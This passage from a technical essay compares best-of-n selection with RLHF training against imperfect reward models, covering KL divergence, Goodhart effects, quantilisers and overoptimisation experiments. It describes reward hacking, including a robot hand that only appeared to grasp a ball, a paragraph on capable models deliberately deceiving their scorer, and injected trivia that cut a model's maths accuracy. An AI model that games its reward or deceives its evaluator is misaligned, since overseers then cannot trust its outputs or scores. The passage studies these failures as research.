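Training can move a model's outputs much further from the base distribution than selection can. Chan remarked that reinforcement learning routinely finds outputs 30 nats or more away. Moving the distribution that far by accepting only outputs above a threshold would take e³⁰, or about 10¹³, draws per answer, and best-of-n would take about three times as many. At a million answers per second, 10¹³ draws for one prompt would take around four months.

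Training can do this because KL divergence adds up over the tokens in a text. If training shifts the choice of each token by an average of 0.1 nats, a mild change, the total for a 300-token answer is 30 nats.

But KL divergence, measured in nats, shows how much a model's output distribution has changed, not how much its outputs have improved. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a model raise its KL divergence without affecting either the proxy reward or the gold reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. A model that learned to begin every answer with the same odd greeting could move 30 nats without becoming any more capable. Training that moves a model 30 nats therefore may not have drawn out what a search through 10¹³ samples would have found.

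For tasks with a right answer, pass@k is a more direct measure. If each sample is correct with probability p and samples are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.001, a thousand samples include a correct answer 63% of the time, and about 4,600 samples do so 99% of the time. Training the model to answer correctly every time would require a KL divergence from the starting model of at least log(1/p), or 6.9 nats. On a task with one clear notion of correctness, a shift of 30 nats is necessary only if the starting model succeeds about once in 10¹³ attempts.

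Samples from the same prompt are independent, but p varies between problems, so using an average p in the formula can greatly overestimate how many problems the model will solve. Suppose a model has a 1% chance on a tenth of the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average p is 0.001, for which the formula gives a 63% success rate with a thousand samples per problem, but the model would solve only about 10% of the test.

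A high pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out a correct answer. Suppose each sample has a 0.001 probability of being correct, and an automatic check accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. About ten wrong answers then pass for every correct one. A developer who returns one of the accepted answers at random is right about 9% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't raise that rate. Ideal RLHF with the same check as its reward has the same problem, because it multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. The trained model could pass the check almost every time but be correct only about 9% of the time.

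### Looking good and being good

Davidad argues that people who rate answers make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". In ordinary text, the features that impress raters tend to go with the features they care about, so writing that looks well reasoned is more often coherent and consistent with other information. A model trained to predict text reproduces some of this correlation. On this argument, reinforcement learning breaks the correlation by pushing the model to look good by whatever means work. Filtering preserves it because it only chooses among outputs that the model wrote in its usual way.

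Participants called this problem causal Goodhart, a term from a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs fails for extreme ones. Longer answers might really be better up to a page and worse after that, and a reward model trained only on short answers wouldn't reflect this.

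Erik Jenner gave a simple example of the causal problem. Let X be how good an output looks and Y how good it is. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are positively correlated. Jenner gave no figure for the correlation, but suppose it is 0.6. Out of 1,000 samples, the one with the highest X has an X of about 3.2 on average, and its expected Y is 0.6 times that, or about 1.9. Selection therefore improves the outputs, but Y rises by less than X. A developer could instead change the model so that a typical output has an X of 3.2. If the change shifts only the mean of X, the average Y stays at 0, so the outputs look as good as the selected ones but are no better than before.

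Shlegeris replied that RL with a KL penalty should end up at the reweighted distribution derived above, and that this doesn't generally cause more causal Goodhart than best-of-n. Jenner's example supports him. Multiplying the joint distribution of X and Y by exp(X/β) moves the mean of X by 1/β and the mean of Y by 0.6/β. If β is chosen so that X averages 3.2, Y averages 1.9, the same as under selection. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is then 5.3 nats, compared with 8.2 if only the mean of X shifts. The penalty therefore discourages the change that Jenner worried about, because outputs that look very good without being good were rare under the starting model.

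Jenner later said that he hadn't had the Bayesian result in mind and that it made him less sure. His narrower point, that changing the weights can destroy a correlation in a way that selection can't, still stands. He also said he was unsure what kinds of changes RLHF makes. Whether the danger is real therefore depends on how close training gets to the ideal distribution.

### A model with limited options

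Sam Marks offered a more detailed example, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, of one way training can fall short of the ideal. A model contains three modules. Module A optimizes outputs for both truth and persuasiveness, module B only for truth, and module C only for persuasiveness. The model gives each module a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An output's truth is the weighted sum of A's and B's contributions, and its persuasiveness is the weighted sum of A's and C's. The developer can measure only persuasiveness.

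Suppose the modules start with equal weights and their contributions vary independently, with means of 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and a standard deviation of 1 for each. Outputs then average 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. Choosing the most persuasive of about 36 outputs raises average persuasiveness to 2 and average truth to 1.17, because a high contribution from A raises both. Reinforcement learning that can only adjust the weights would put all the weight on C, the most persuasive module. Average persuasiveness would again be 2, but truth would fall to 0.

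Marks noted that the result reverses if A is more persuasive than C. If A averages 2 and C averages 1, training gives all the weight to A, and truth rises to 2. Selecting outputs until persuasiveness reaches 2 raises truth only to 1.5. So the example isn't a general argument for selection. Training strengthens whatever most effectively produces high scores, and the result depends on whether that also produces what the developer wants.

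The example also shows why selection may not be a practical alternative to training. If C's average contribution were 4 instead of 2, training could reach an average persuasiveness of 4 by using C alone. Selection would need well over a million samples per answer to reach the same level, because only rare combinations of the existing modules would produce it.

Paul Christiano replied that Marks's model can't represent the distribution that selection produces. Its weights must add up to 1, so it can't use more of C without using less of A and B. More persuasion therefore means less truth only because the model's abilities are limited. Christiano argued that with a KL penalty, this kind of mismatch can arise only from such a limit. Without the penalty, the result depends on the details of gradient descent, and he wasn't sure which method would do better, although the two seemed quite similar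 to him in practice.

Marks thought the important restriction was instead that his model can only mix three fixed distributions. No choice of weights would reproduce the ideal reweighted distribution, even if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. He expected that a real network might also struggle to approximate the ideal distribution, since multiplying every output's probability by an exponential factor could produce a strange distribution. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may be unable to represent the posterior. Still, Marks treated his example as weak evidence, because in it increasing n in best-of-n never makes outputs less true, whereas experiments had found that best-of-n can also overoptimise.

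### Rare outputs with very wrong scores

Rohin Shah expected extremal Goodhart to be a worse problem for selection than for training, because training can reach a high score by changing how the model produces outputs, while selection can only search for more extreme outputs. He also doubted that it helps to treat causal and extremal Goodhart as separate categories. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer only because nobody filters hard enough to get outputs rated as highly as a trained model's.

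Davidad expected extremal Goodhart to matter less. He thought some of the answers that people approve of most are also as useful as possible, so high approval doesn't force usefulness down. Jenner wasn't convinced, because if raters feel more confident about simple answers, and the simplest convincing answer is usually false, the most approved answers could be bad under both RLHF and filtering. He at first accepted that RLHF seemed worse than filtering on causal Goodhart, but became much less sure once he thought of the Bayesian result.

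Chan then gave an example in which ideal RLHF does much worse than selection. A model can write a million ordinary sentences, all about equally likely, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. It can also write one faulty sentence that the scorer mistakenly rates at 100,000. A developer who accepts only sentences scoring above 99 gets the faulty one about once in 10,000 answers, because about 10,000 good sentences also pass.

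The ideal RLHF distribution multiplies the faulty sentence's probability by exp(100,000/β). β must be above roughly 7,200 to keep that sentence below half of all outputs. But at that value, a sentence that scores 100 is only about 1.4% more likely than one that scores 0, and the ordinary sentences average 50.1 instead of 50. Lowering β enough to improve the ordinary sentences makes the model write the faulty one almost every time. The penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. Always writing a one-in-a-million sentence adds only 13.8 nats of divergence, and the mistaken score easily outweighs the resulting penalty.

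Best-of-n returns the faulty sentence whenever that sentence is among the samples, so the pass@k formula also gives the probability of a fault. With n = 100, the fault appears once in 10,000 answers, and the other answers average about 99. With n = 1,000,000, the fault appears in 63% of answers.

Chan noted that his example depends on a huge scoring error that the developer hasn't removed, for instance by clipping. If scores are clipped at 100, ideal RLHF with β = 10 produces the faulty sentence about once in 100,000 answers, and the other answers have an average score of 90. So the comparison can reverse depending on the size of the largest scoring error.

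### Quantilisers

Chan also brought up quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor studied in 2015. A q-quantiliser ranks possible actions by score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their probabilities under a trusted starting distribution. With q = 0.01 it samples from the top 1%, like the sampling with a threshold of 99 in Chan's example.

A q-quantiliser can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the starting distribution causes an average harm of c, the quantiliser causes an average harm of at most c/q, even if nobody has identified the harm or can measure it. When q is 0.01, a disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher expected score while guaranteeing that the average of every possible kind of harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q.

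Chan described best-of-n as an approximate quantiliser. It can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, so best-of-100 has the same worst-case limit as sampling from the top 1%. The KL-penalised optimum has no such limit unless the scores are bounded. But Chan added that it has a different worst-case guarantee, because it does as well as possible against the worst true reward within a certain distance of the proxy. Which guarantee a developer should prefer depends on whether the score is slightly wrong for many outputs or hugely wrong for a few.

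Both guarantees are relative to the starting model, so a factor of 100 is reassuring only if harmful outputs were very rare in that model. If 2% of its outputs were harmful, the bound on the harmful share of the top 1% would be 200%, which rules out nothing.

### How many samples are too many?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse selection with an imperfect reward model in more detail. They define the reward model's error, ε, as the square root of its average squared error on the starting model's outputs. They compare best-of-n with an ideal distribution over good answers, and use a coverage number, C, to measure how hard that distribution is to reach. C is the average, over the ideal distribution's outputs, of how many times more likely each output is under that distribution than under the starting model, so it is large when the starting model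 rarely produces good answers.

For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bound on how far best-of-n falls short of the ideal is

C/n + ε√n.

The first part of the bound is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, which shrinks with more samples. The second is the risk of choosing an answer because its score is wrong. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely, so it increases the average squared error by at most a factor of n, and the typical error by at most a factor of √n. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.03 for n = 10, 0.20 for n = 100, 0.33 for n = 1,000 and 1.00 for n = 10,000. It is lowest at about n = 160.

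An upper bound could be too pessimistic, so Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does get worse at about the rate √n. In the hardest cases, even the best choice of n leaves a shortfall that scales with ε^(2/3), while the best possible method leaves one that scales with ε. For ε = 0.001, those shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants. The gap arises because raising n increases both the chance of drawing a good answer and the exposure to the reward model's mistakes.

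However, best-of-n is close to optimal if the developer chooses n well and no answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the ideal distribution as under the starting model. Huang and colleagues suspect that this explains why best-of-n does well on problems with a single right or wrong answer. They expect it to do less well when graders assess, for example, the whole proof rather than just the final number.

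Their alternative uses another penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the size of the change in probability instead of its logarithm. It multiplies each output's probability by (r − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This factor grows linearly with the score, not exponentially. In Chan's example with β = 10, this method produces the faulty sentence about 1% of the time, and the other outputs have an average score of about 85. That is worse than accepting only scores above 99, but far better than any KL penalty can do without clipping.

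Huang and colleagues show how to sample from this distribution without any training, and prove that drawing more samples never pushes the method's performance below a fixed level. They also point out that in some cases no choice of β lets the KL-penalised optimum match their guarantee. Approximating that optimum by rejection sampling can take about exp(R/β) samples, where R is the highest possible score. For R = 1 and β = 0.05 that is nearly 500 million, while their method needs about 20 multiplied by a logarithmic factor. In one experiment, using a weak reward model to choose the best of 8,192 answers to school maths problems reduced accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by about 0.9%. With a much better reward model, ordinary best-of-n did slightly better than the new method.

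### Which assumptions real training breaks

Shlegeris's reply to davidad assumes that training reaches or approaches the KL-penalised optimum, but real training often omits the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their experiments because it raised the proxy reward without improving the gold reward, and otherwise had much the same effect as stopping early. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the Bayesian result formally holds when the only restraint is early stopping or PPO's limit on each update. They add that such results are only suggestive of what happens in practice. Very different changes to a model can produce the same KL divergence, and in Jenner's example one change keeps the correlation while another destroys it.

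Liu and colleagues describe PPO as only an approximate way of solving the problem, even with an explicit penalty. The network has to generalise from scores on a limited number of sampled outputs. Davidad worried that gradient descent would make the model's outputs collapse to a few kinds before the penalty had any effect. In response, Chan proposed a larger penalty. This may prevent the collapse, but it also gives up some of the performance that training was meant to add.

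Selection avoids these problems because it samples from the distribution that the theory describes. A developer can also measure the reward model's average error on the outputs that selection will choose from, although a small test may miss the rare errors that matter most. After training, the outputs come from a different distribution, so the old measurement may no longer apply. A trained model can move much further from the original model on some prompts than on others, whereas best-of-n has the same limit for every prompt.

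The mathematics for both methods also treats the model as a fixed source of outputs with no aim of its own, but a capable model might deliberately write outputs that exploit the scorer's mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this adversarial Goodhart, and didn't think the models they studied could do it. If a model did, the highest-scoring output could be the one that best deceives the scorer, and Taylor's limit would offer little protection because harmful outputs would no longer be rare.

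A reward model's error also depends on what counts as the true reward. Davidad pointed out that a person's quick rating is itself a proxy for what a group of researchers would conclude with unlimited time and help. A reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly might still be far from the researchers' conclusions, and neither a KL penalty nor a well-chosen n would correct that error.

How selection compares with training depends on whether the developer holds the number of nats or the score equal. For the same number of nats, best-of-n raises an output's rank almost as much as any method can. For the same score, the two methods give equally good outputs in Jenner's example if training reaches the optimum, and selection does better if training takes the shortcut. Selection becomes impractical after about ten nats, so a developer who needs to go further has to train the model or start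 with a more capable one.

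## Experiments on optimising an imperfect measure of quality

Theory doesn't settle how far a developer can optimise against a real reward model before outputs get worse, or whether selection or training harms quality more in the process. Measuring this with human raters would take a great many ratings, because the effects are small and researchers have to check quality at many points. So in October 2022, Gao and colleagues used a model in place of the raters, and many later experiments have followed their design.

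### A model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work to provide the gold reward, the score that defined how good a response was. They made 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. A proxy learns from the gold model much as an ordinary reward model learns from contractors, except that researchers can use the gold model to score any output at almost no cost.

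In most experiments, the model being optimised had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimised its outputs against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score. They set the starting model's average gold score to 0. The gold score rose and then fell with both methods.

### The two curves

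Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, R, closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method (this β is not the KL penalty from the last section). The α term is a steady gain for each unit of d. The β term is a loss that eventually outgrows the gain. Under best-of-n the loss grows with d², and under RL it grows more slowly, with d log d.

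If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising the proxy would raise the gold score more slowly than the proxy score but never lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data.

The best-of-n formula was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

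The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.7 and β = 0.25 for RL. These constants are invented, but they roughly match the reported pattern.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 36 | 10¹⁶ | −1.20 | 1.51 |

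Here best-of-n peaks at 1.25, after 6.25 nats. RL peaks at 1.51 after about 37 nats and doesn't fall back to zero until about 270. Pushing best-of-n far past its peak would be too expensive for most developers because of the number of samples it requires. They face no similar barrier with RL, where they can simply continue the training run.

### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found that RL needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and that overoptimisation also begins at a higher divergence. Each RL step changes the model left by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while under best-of-n it grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

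KL divergence therefore can't be used to rank the methods by danger. In the invented example, a limit of 9 nats would stop RL well short of its best result but let best-of-n go past its peak. A trained model at 36 nats has nine times the KL divergence of a best-of-n system at 4 nats, yet its outputs have the higher gold score. Within one method, a rising KL divergence is still a useful warning.

Comparing the methods by proxy score is fairer, since both methods optimise it, and makes them look much more alike. At first, RL needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaks higher. A developer who wants a modest improvement would therefore exploit the proxy less by using best-of-n, while one who wants the highest gold score would do better with RL. The higher peak fits Shlegeris's premise that RLHF gets more out of a model, although a reward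 model's rating of answers to everyday instructions is a weak measure of capability.

The similarity is also evidence against a strong version of davidad's objection. These RL runs had no KL penalty, so the Bayesian result didn't apply to them, and training could have made outputs look good without making them better. If training generally did that and selection didn't, the gold score should have started falling at a much lower proxy score under RL than under selection. The larger gap early in training might be a mild form of this problem.

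In the separate runs with a KL penalty, changing the penalty's strength didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, so it doesn't show that KL penalties are useless in general. PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they didn't know why.

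The size of the model being optimised made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better outputs than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. On this evidence, using a smaller model neither helps nor hurts when the reward is flawed, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The size of the reward model mattered more, as β fell steadily when the proxies got larger. The amount of data also mattered, since proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

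### What a gold reward model misses

The gold score is itself the output of a model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture any difference between the labels and what people want. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback in earlier work, that only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on those raters' judgments would have given this a high score.

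Davidad's point that human approval is only a proxy for considered judgement also applies here. The InstructGPT reward model predicts contractors' choices, so the gold curve peaks where outputs stop improving according to a model of those contractors. Quality as measured by considered judgement may have peaked earlier.

The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture, so they may share mistakes. A flaw that both reward raises both scores, so it doesn't show up as a gap between them. This is another reason the experiment may understate how much overoptimisation people would see. Training might exploit more of these shared mistakes than selection does, because it moves further from the starting model, but this experiment can't test that.

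### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model. The formula for ideal RLHF gives the ideal model for a given reward. DPO reverses this formula to calculate, from a model's probabilities, the reward for which that model would be ideal. Training adjusts the weights until these implied rewards predict which response people preferred.

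Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths for each. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. Quality again rose and then fell as models moved further from their starting point. Runs with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of the training data.

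So overoptimisation persists without a reward model. To explain why, Rafailov and colleagues consider a prompt with three possible responses and two contradictory judgements, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. A model that gives A and B half the time each fits these data as well as possible. So does a model that nearly always gives C, which no rater has seen, because the data constrain only the balance between A and B. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible responses, so training can raise the probability of many unrated ones.

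The RL formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. A curve's exact shape is therefore weak evidence about which process produced it.

Model size mattered more here than in the earlier experiment. Under the same penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised at all. Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. These results count against the view that smaller models are safer when the training signal is flawed. But each model supplies its own implied reward, so a smaller model also means a smaller reward model, which may explain the result.

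### Accurate judges that make poor teachers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows that the reward model that scores best on a fixed set of comparisons can be the wrong one to train with. Its judges are language models that read two stories and write a verdict, either at once or after reasoning in writing. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, had learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It labelled data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which then supplied the preferences for training story-writing models. These models kept writing new stories for the judges to compare, so the material changed as training went on.

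Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with judges that answered immediately produced writers that the gold judge rated higher. With one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's gold Elo rating (computed from head-to-head comparisons) peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. A writer trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had reached 542 by that point. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer.

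Raychev and colleagues used different training methods for the two kinds of judge, so written reasoning may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. Even so, the drop from 803 to 501 illustrates the weakness of training noted in the last section, that a judge's measured accuracy may not carry over to the trained model's outputs.

### How much optimisation the data support

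A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, put this into a formula. For M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The derivation treats optimisation as a selection task in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Applying K nats of optimisation is roughly like taking the best of e^K responses, which on average is about σ√(2K) better than a typical one. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the others. If a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt, the developer can do no better than choose from about 2pM known responses, for a gain of about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The actual gain is the lower of these two limits.

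Once K exceeds about log(pM), there is no more information to guide further optimisation, which then risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats. If p were 1, making full use of the 30 nats that Chan mentioned would take about 10¹³ comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They found the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M for this proxy when the labels were noisy. The results strongly support the peak growing slowly with the amount of data, but give weaker support to the square root.

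The theory's explanation of the results is also less certain than its fit to them. In the experiments, proxies produced gains on new responses to 128 new prompts, so the proxies must have generalised from their training data. The theory represents this generalisation only crudely, through p. It assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, which would mean that a proxy could produce no gains on responses that no one had compared.

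Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights a pool of 8,192 stored responses according to the ideal RLHF formula, but didn't train any policy by RL. The two methods gave almost the same pattern, as one would expect from the theory of ideal RLHF. A pool of that size can't show a shift of more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and reweighting stored responses can't show what gradient descent does to a network. The paper leaves policy training and real human preferences to future work, so its formula isn't yet a safe guide to how far to optimise in an RLHF run.

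### Less trusting selection

Best-of-n suffers from a winner's curse, since the output with the highest score is likely to be one that the scorer overrated. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n and a wider family of similar methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so a developer who has found a peak doesn't need to look for another.

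HedgeTune, a tool from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the peak using a sample of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a better reward model that is too slow for everyday use. HedgeTune can choose n for best-of-n, or set the strength of a softer rule that picks among the samples at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the proxy score. A lower λ gives the score less weight. In one test, they made a proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. The softer rule, properly tuned, improved the true reward by about 10% over best-of-n once n reached about 50. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

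Softer selection has worked less well for robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, choosing among 75 candidate movements each time. No single setting gave both the highest rate of safe task completion and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error. The paper calls the benefit of softer selection modest.

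A developer could also discount the scores of unfamiliar outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that best-of-n accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. The paper adapts a principle from reinforcement learning called pessimism, which lowers estimates backed by little evidence. It criticises the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues, described in the last section, as too conservative, because it can reject better answers that are only slightly unusual. Any penalty on unusual answers involves a compromise, since it can mark down both answers that exploit the scorer and the better-than-usual answers a developer hopes to elicit.

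All these methods still return something when every candidate is bad. Pairwise comparisons show which response is better, but not whether either is acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, therefore let a simulated rater reject both. In a small test with a 270-million-parameter model writing film reviews, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 32 increased the average true score but also the number of bad outputs wrongly accepted, from 104 to 210. Drawing two batches of 16 and requiring the winner to pass a stricter threshold cut that number to 63, with a small drop in the average score. The system can decline to answer when nothing passes, which may be acceptable for a customer-service chatbot that can hand over to a person.

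### Retraining the reward model

Developers who use RLHF can periodically collect new judgements on the current model's outputs and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances moved add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. In the invented example, at 36 nats, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gold score by about 1.0, and each further doubling, to four rounds and then eight, would add the same amount again.

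The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining the reward model slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time. It also reports the same pattern of overoptimisation across training methods and model sizes. Retraining can restore a reward model's accuracy in predicting what raters prefer, but it can't correct the raters' own mistakes.

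## Experiments on how much ability each method draws out

Shlegeris's argument assumes that training gets more out of a model than prompting does. Researchers can test this by applying both to the same model. Tests involving human feedback mostly concern chat, where a judge grades the answers. More recent tests mostly use RL with verifiable rewards, on mathematics or code.

### Examples in the prompt against chat tuning

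In 2023 a short prompt seemed able to replace most of the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that describes a helpful, honest assistant and gives three questions with carefully styled answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses to 1,000 instructions, scoring qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety from 1 to 5.

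Meta's base model Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template around the question and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of the version that Meta had tuned with RLHF. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 4.74 with URIAL, and its RLHF version scored 4.67.

Lin and colleagues also checked how the base model ranked each token in the RLHF model's answers at that point in the text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its first three. The rest were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", or parts of safety warnings. The researchers concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model to write like an assistant, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. But they didn't recommend URIAL for every purpose, and thought coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

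Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, which grades answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. Llama 2 70B scored almost as well with URIAL (7.11) as with tuning (7.20). But Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 with tuning, and GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for the tuned GPT-4.

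Much of the shortfall came from the follow-up questions, on which GPT-4's base model scored only 5.04. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. Adding some raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the 7.73 of its tuned version. Adding more single-question examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Part of URIAL's success came from always taking the most likely token and penalising repetition. When Zhao and colleagues did this with no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61, against 7.00 with URIAL.

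The wider gap for newer models may reflect better tuning by their developers as well as a limit of prompting. The tuned models had usually been through supervised fine-tuning too, so these results don't isolate what RLHF adds. They suggest that for a single chat answer, training draws out little more than a good prompt does, which would leave developers little room to use a smaller model.

### Automatic prompt search against RL

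Hand-written prompts may understate what prompting can do. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for better ones. GEPA runs a system on a few tasks, then shows a language model the record of each attempt, its score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. The language model proposes a new prompt, and GEPA keeps it if it scores better on the same tasks. GEPA chooses which prompt to build on from those that do best on at least one task, rather than always using the one with the best average, so it can keep a technique that helps with only one kind of problem.

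They compared it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that rates each output by how far its reward is above or below the average for the same prompt. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba that had already been trained to follow instructions. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs per task.

| Task | Start (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
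| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without exposing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025: contest mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

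GEPA raised scores by 9.6 points on average, and GRPO by 3.7. GEPA's lead was largest on the two document tasks, where the missing knowledge was easy to put into words. One original prompt only asked for a search query based on a question and a summary. An optimised version added that the query should look for relevant documents the first search had missed. GRPO had to teach the model the same thing using a single score per attempt. Contest mathematics is harder to reduce to instructions, and GRPO won by six points on AIME 2025, although that test has only 30 problems.

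The comparison gives prompting two advantages. GEPA received written feedback that GRPO could not use, and 24,000 trial runs is a fairly small number for RL. Agrawal and colleagues themselves note that recent work with GRPO has used up to hundreds of thousands. GRPO's one-point gain on HotpotQA may therefore reflect a short training run more than the limits of RL in general.

GEPA also makes it harder to distinguish drawing out an ability from teaching one. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a reasonable prompt can't supply the capability, but a prompt that contains lessons from thousands of attempts supplies part of it. The prompts developed on Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points. Much of their content must therefore be about the tasks rather than the quirks of one model.

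Prompt search can also hide ability. Agrawal and colleagues searched for harmless-looking text that would lower scores. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder where its answer should have gone.

### Many samples from the base model against RL

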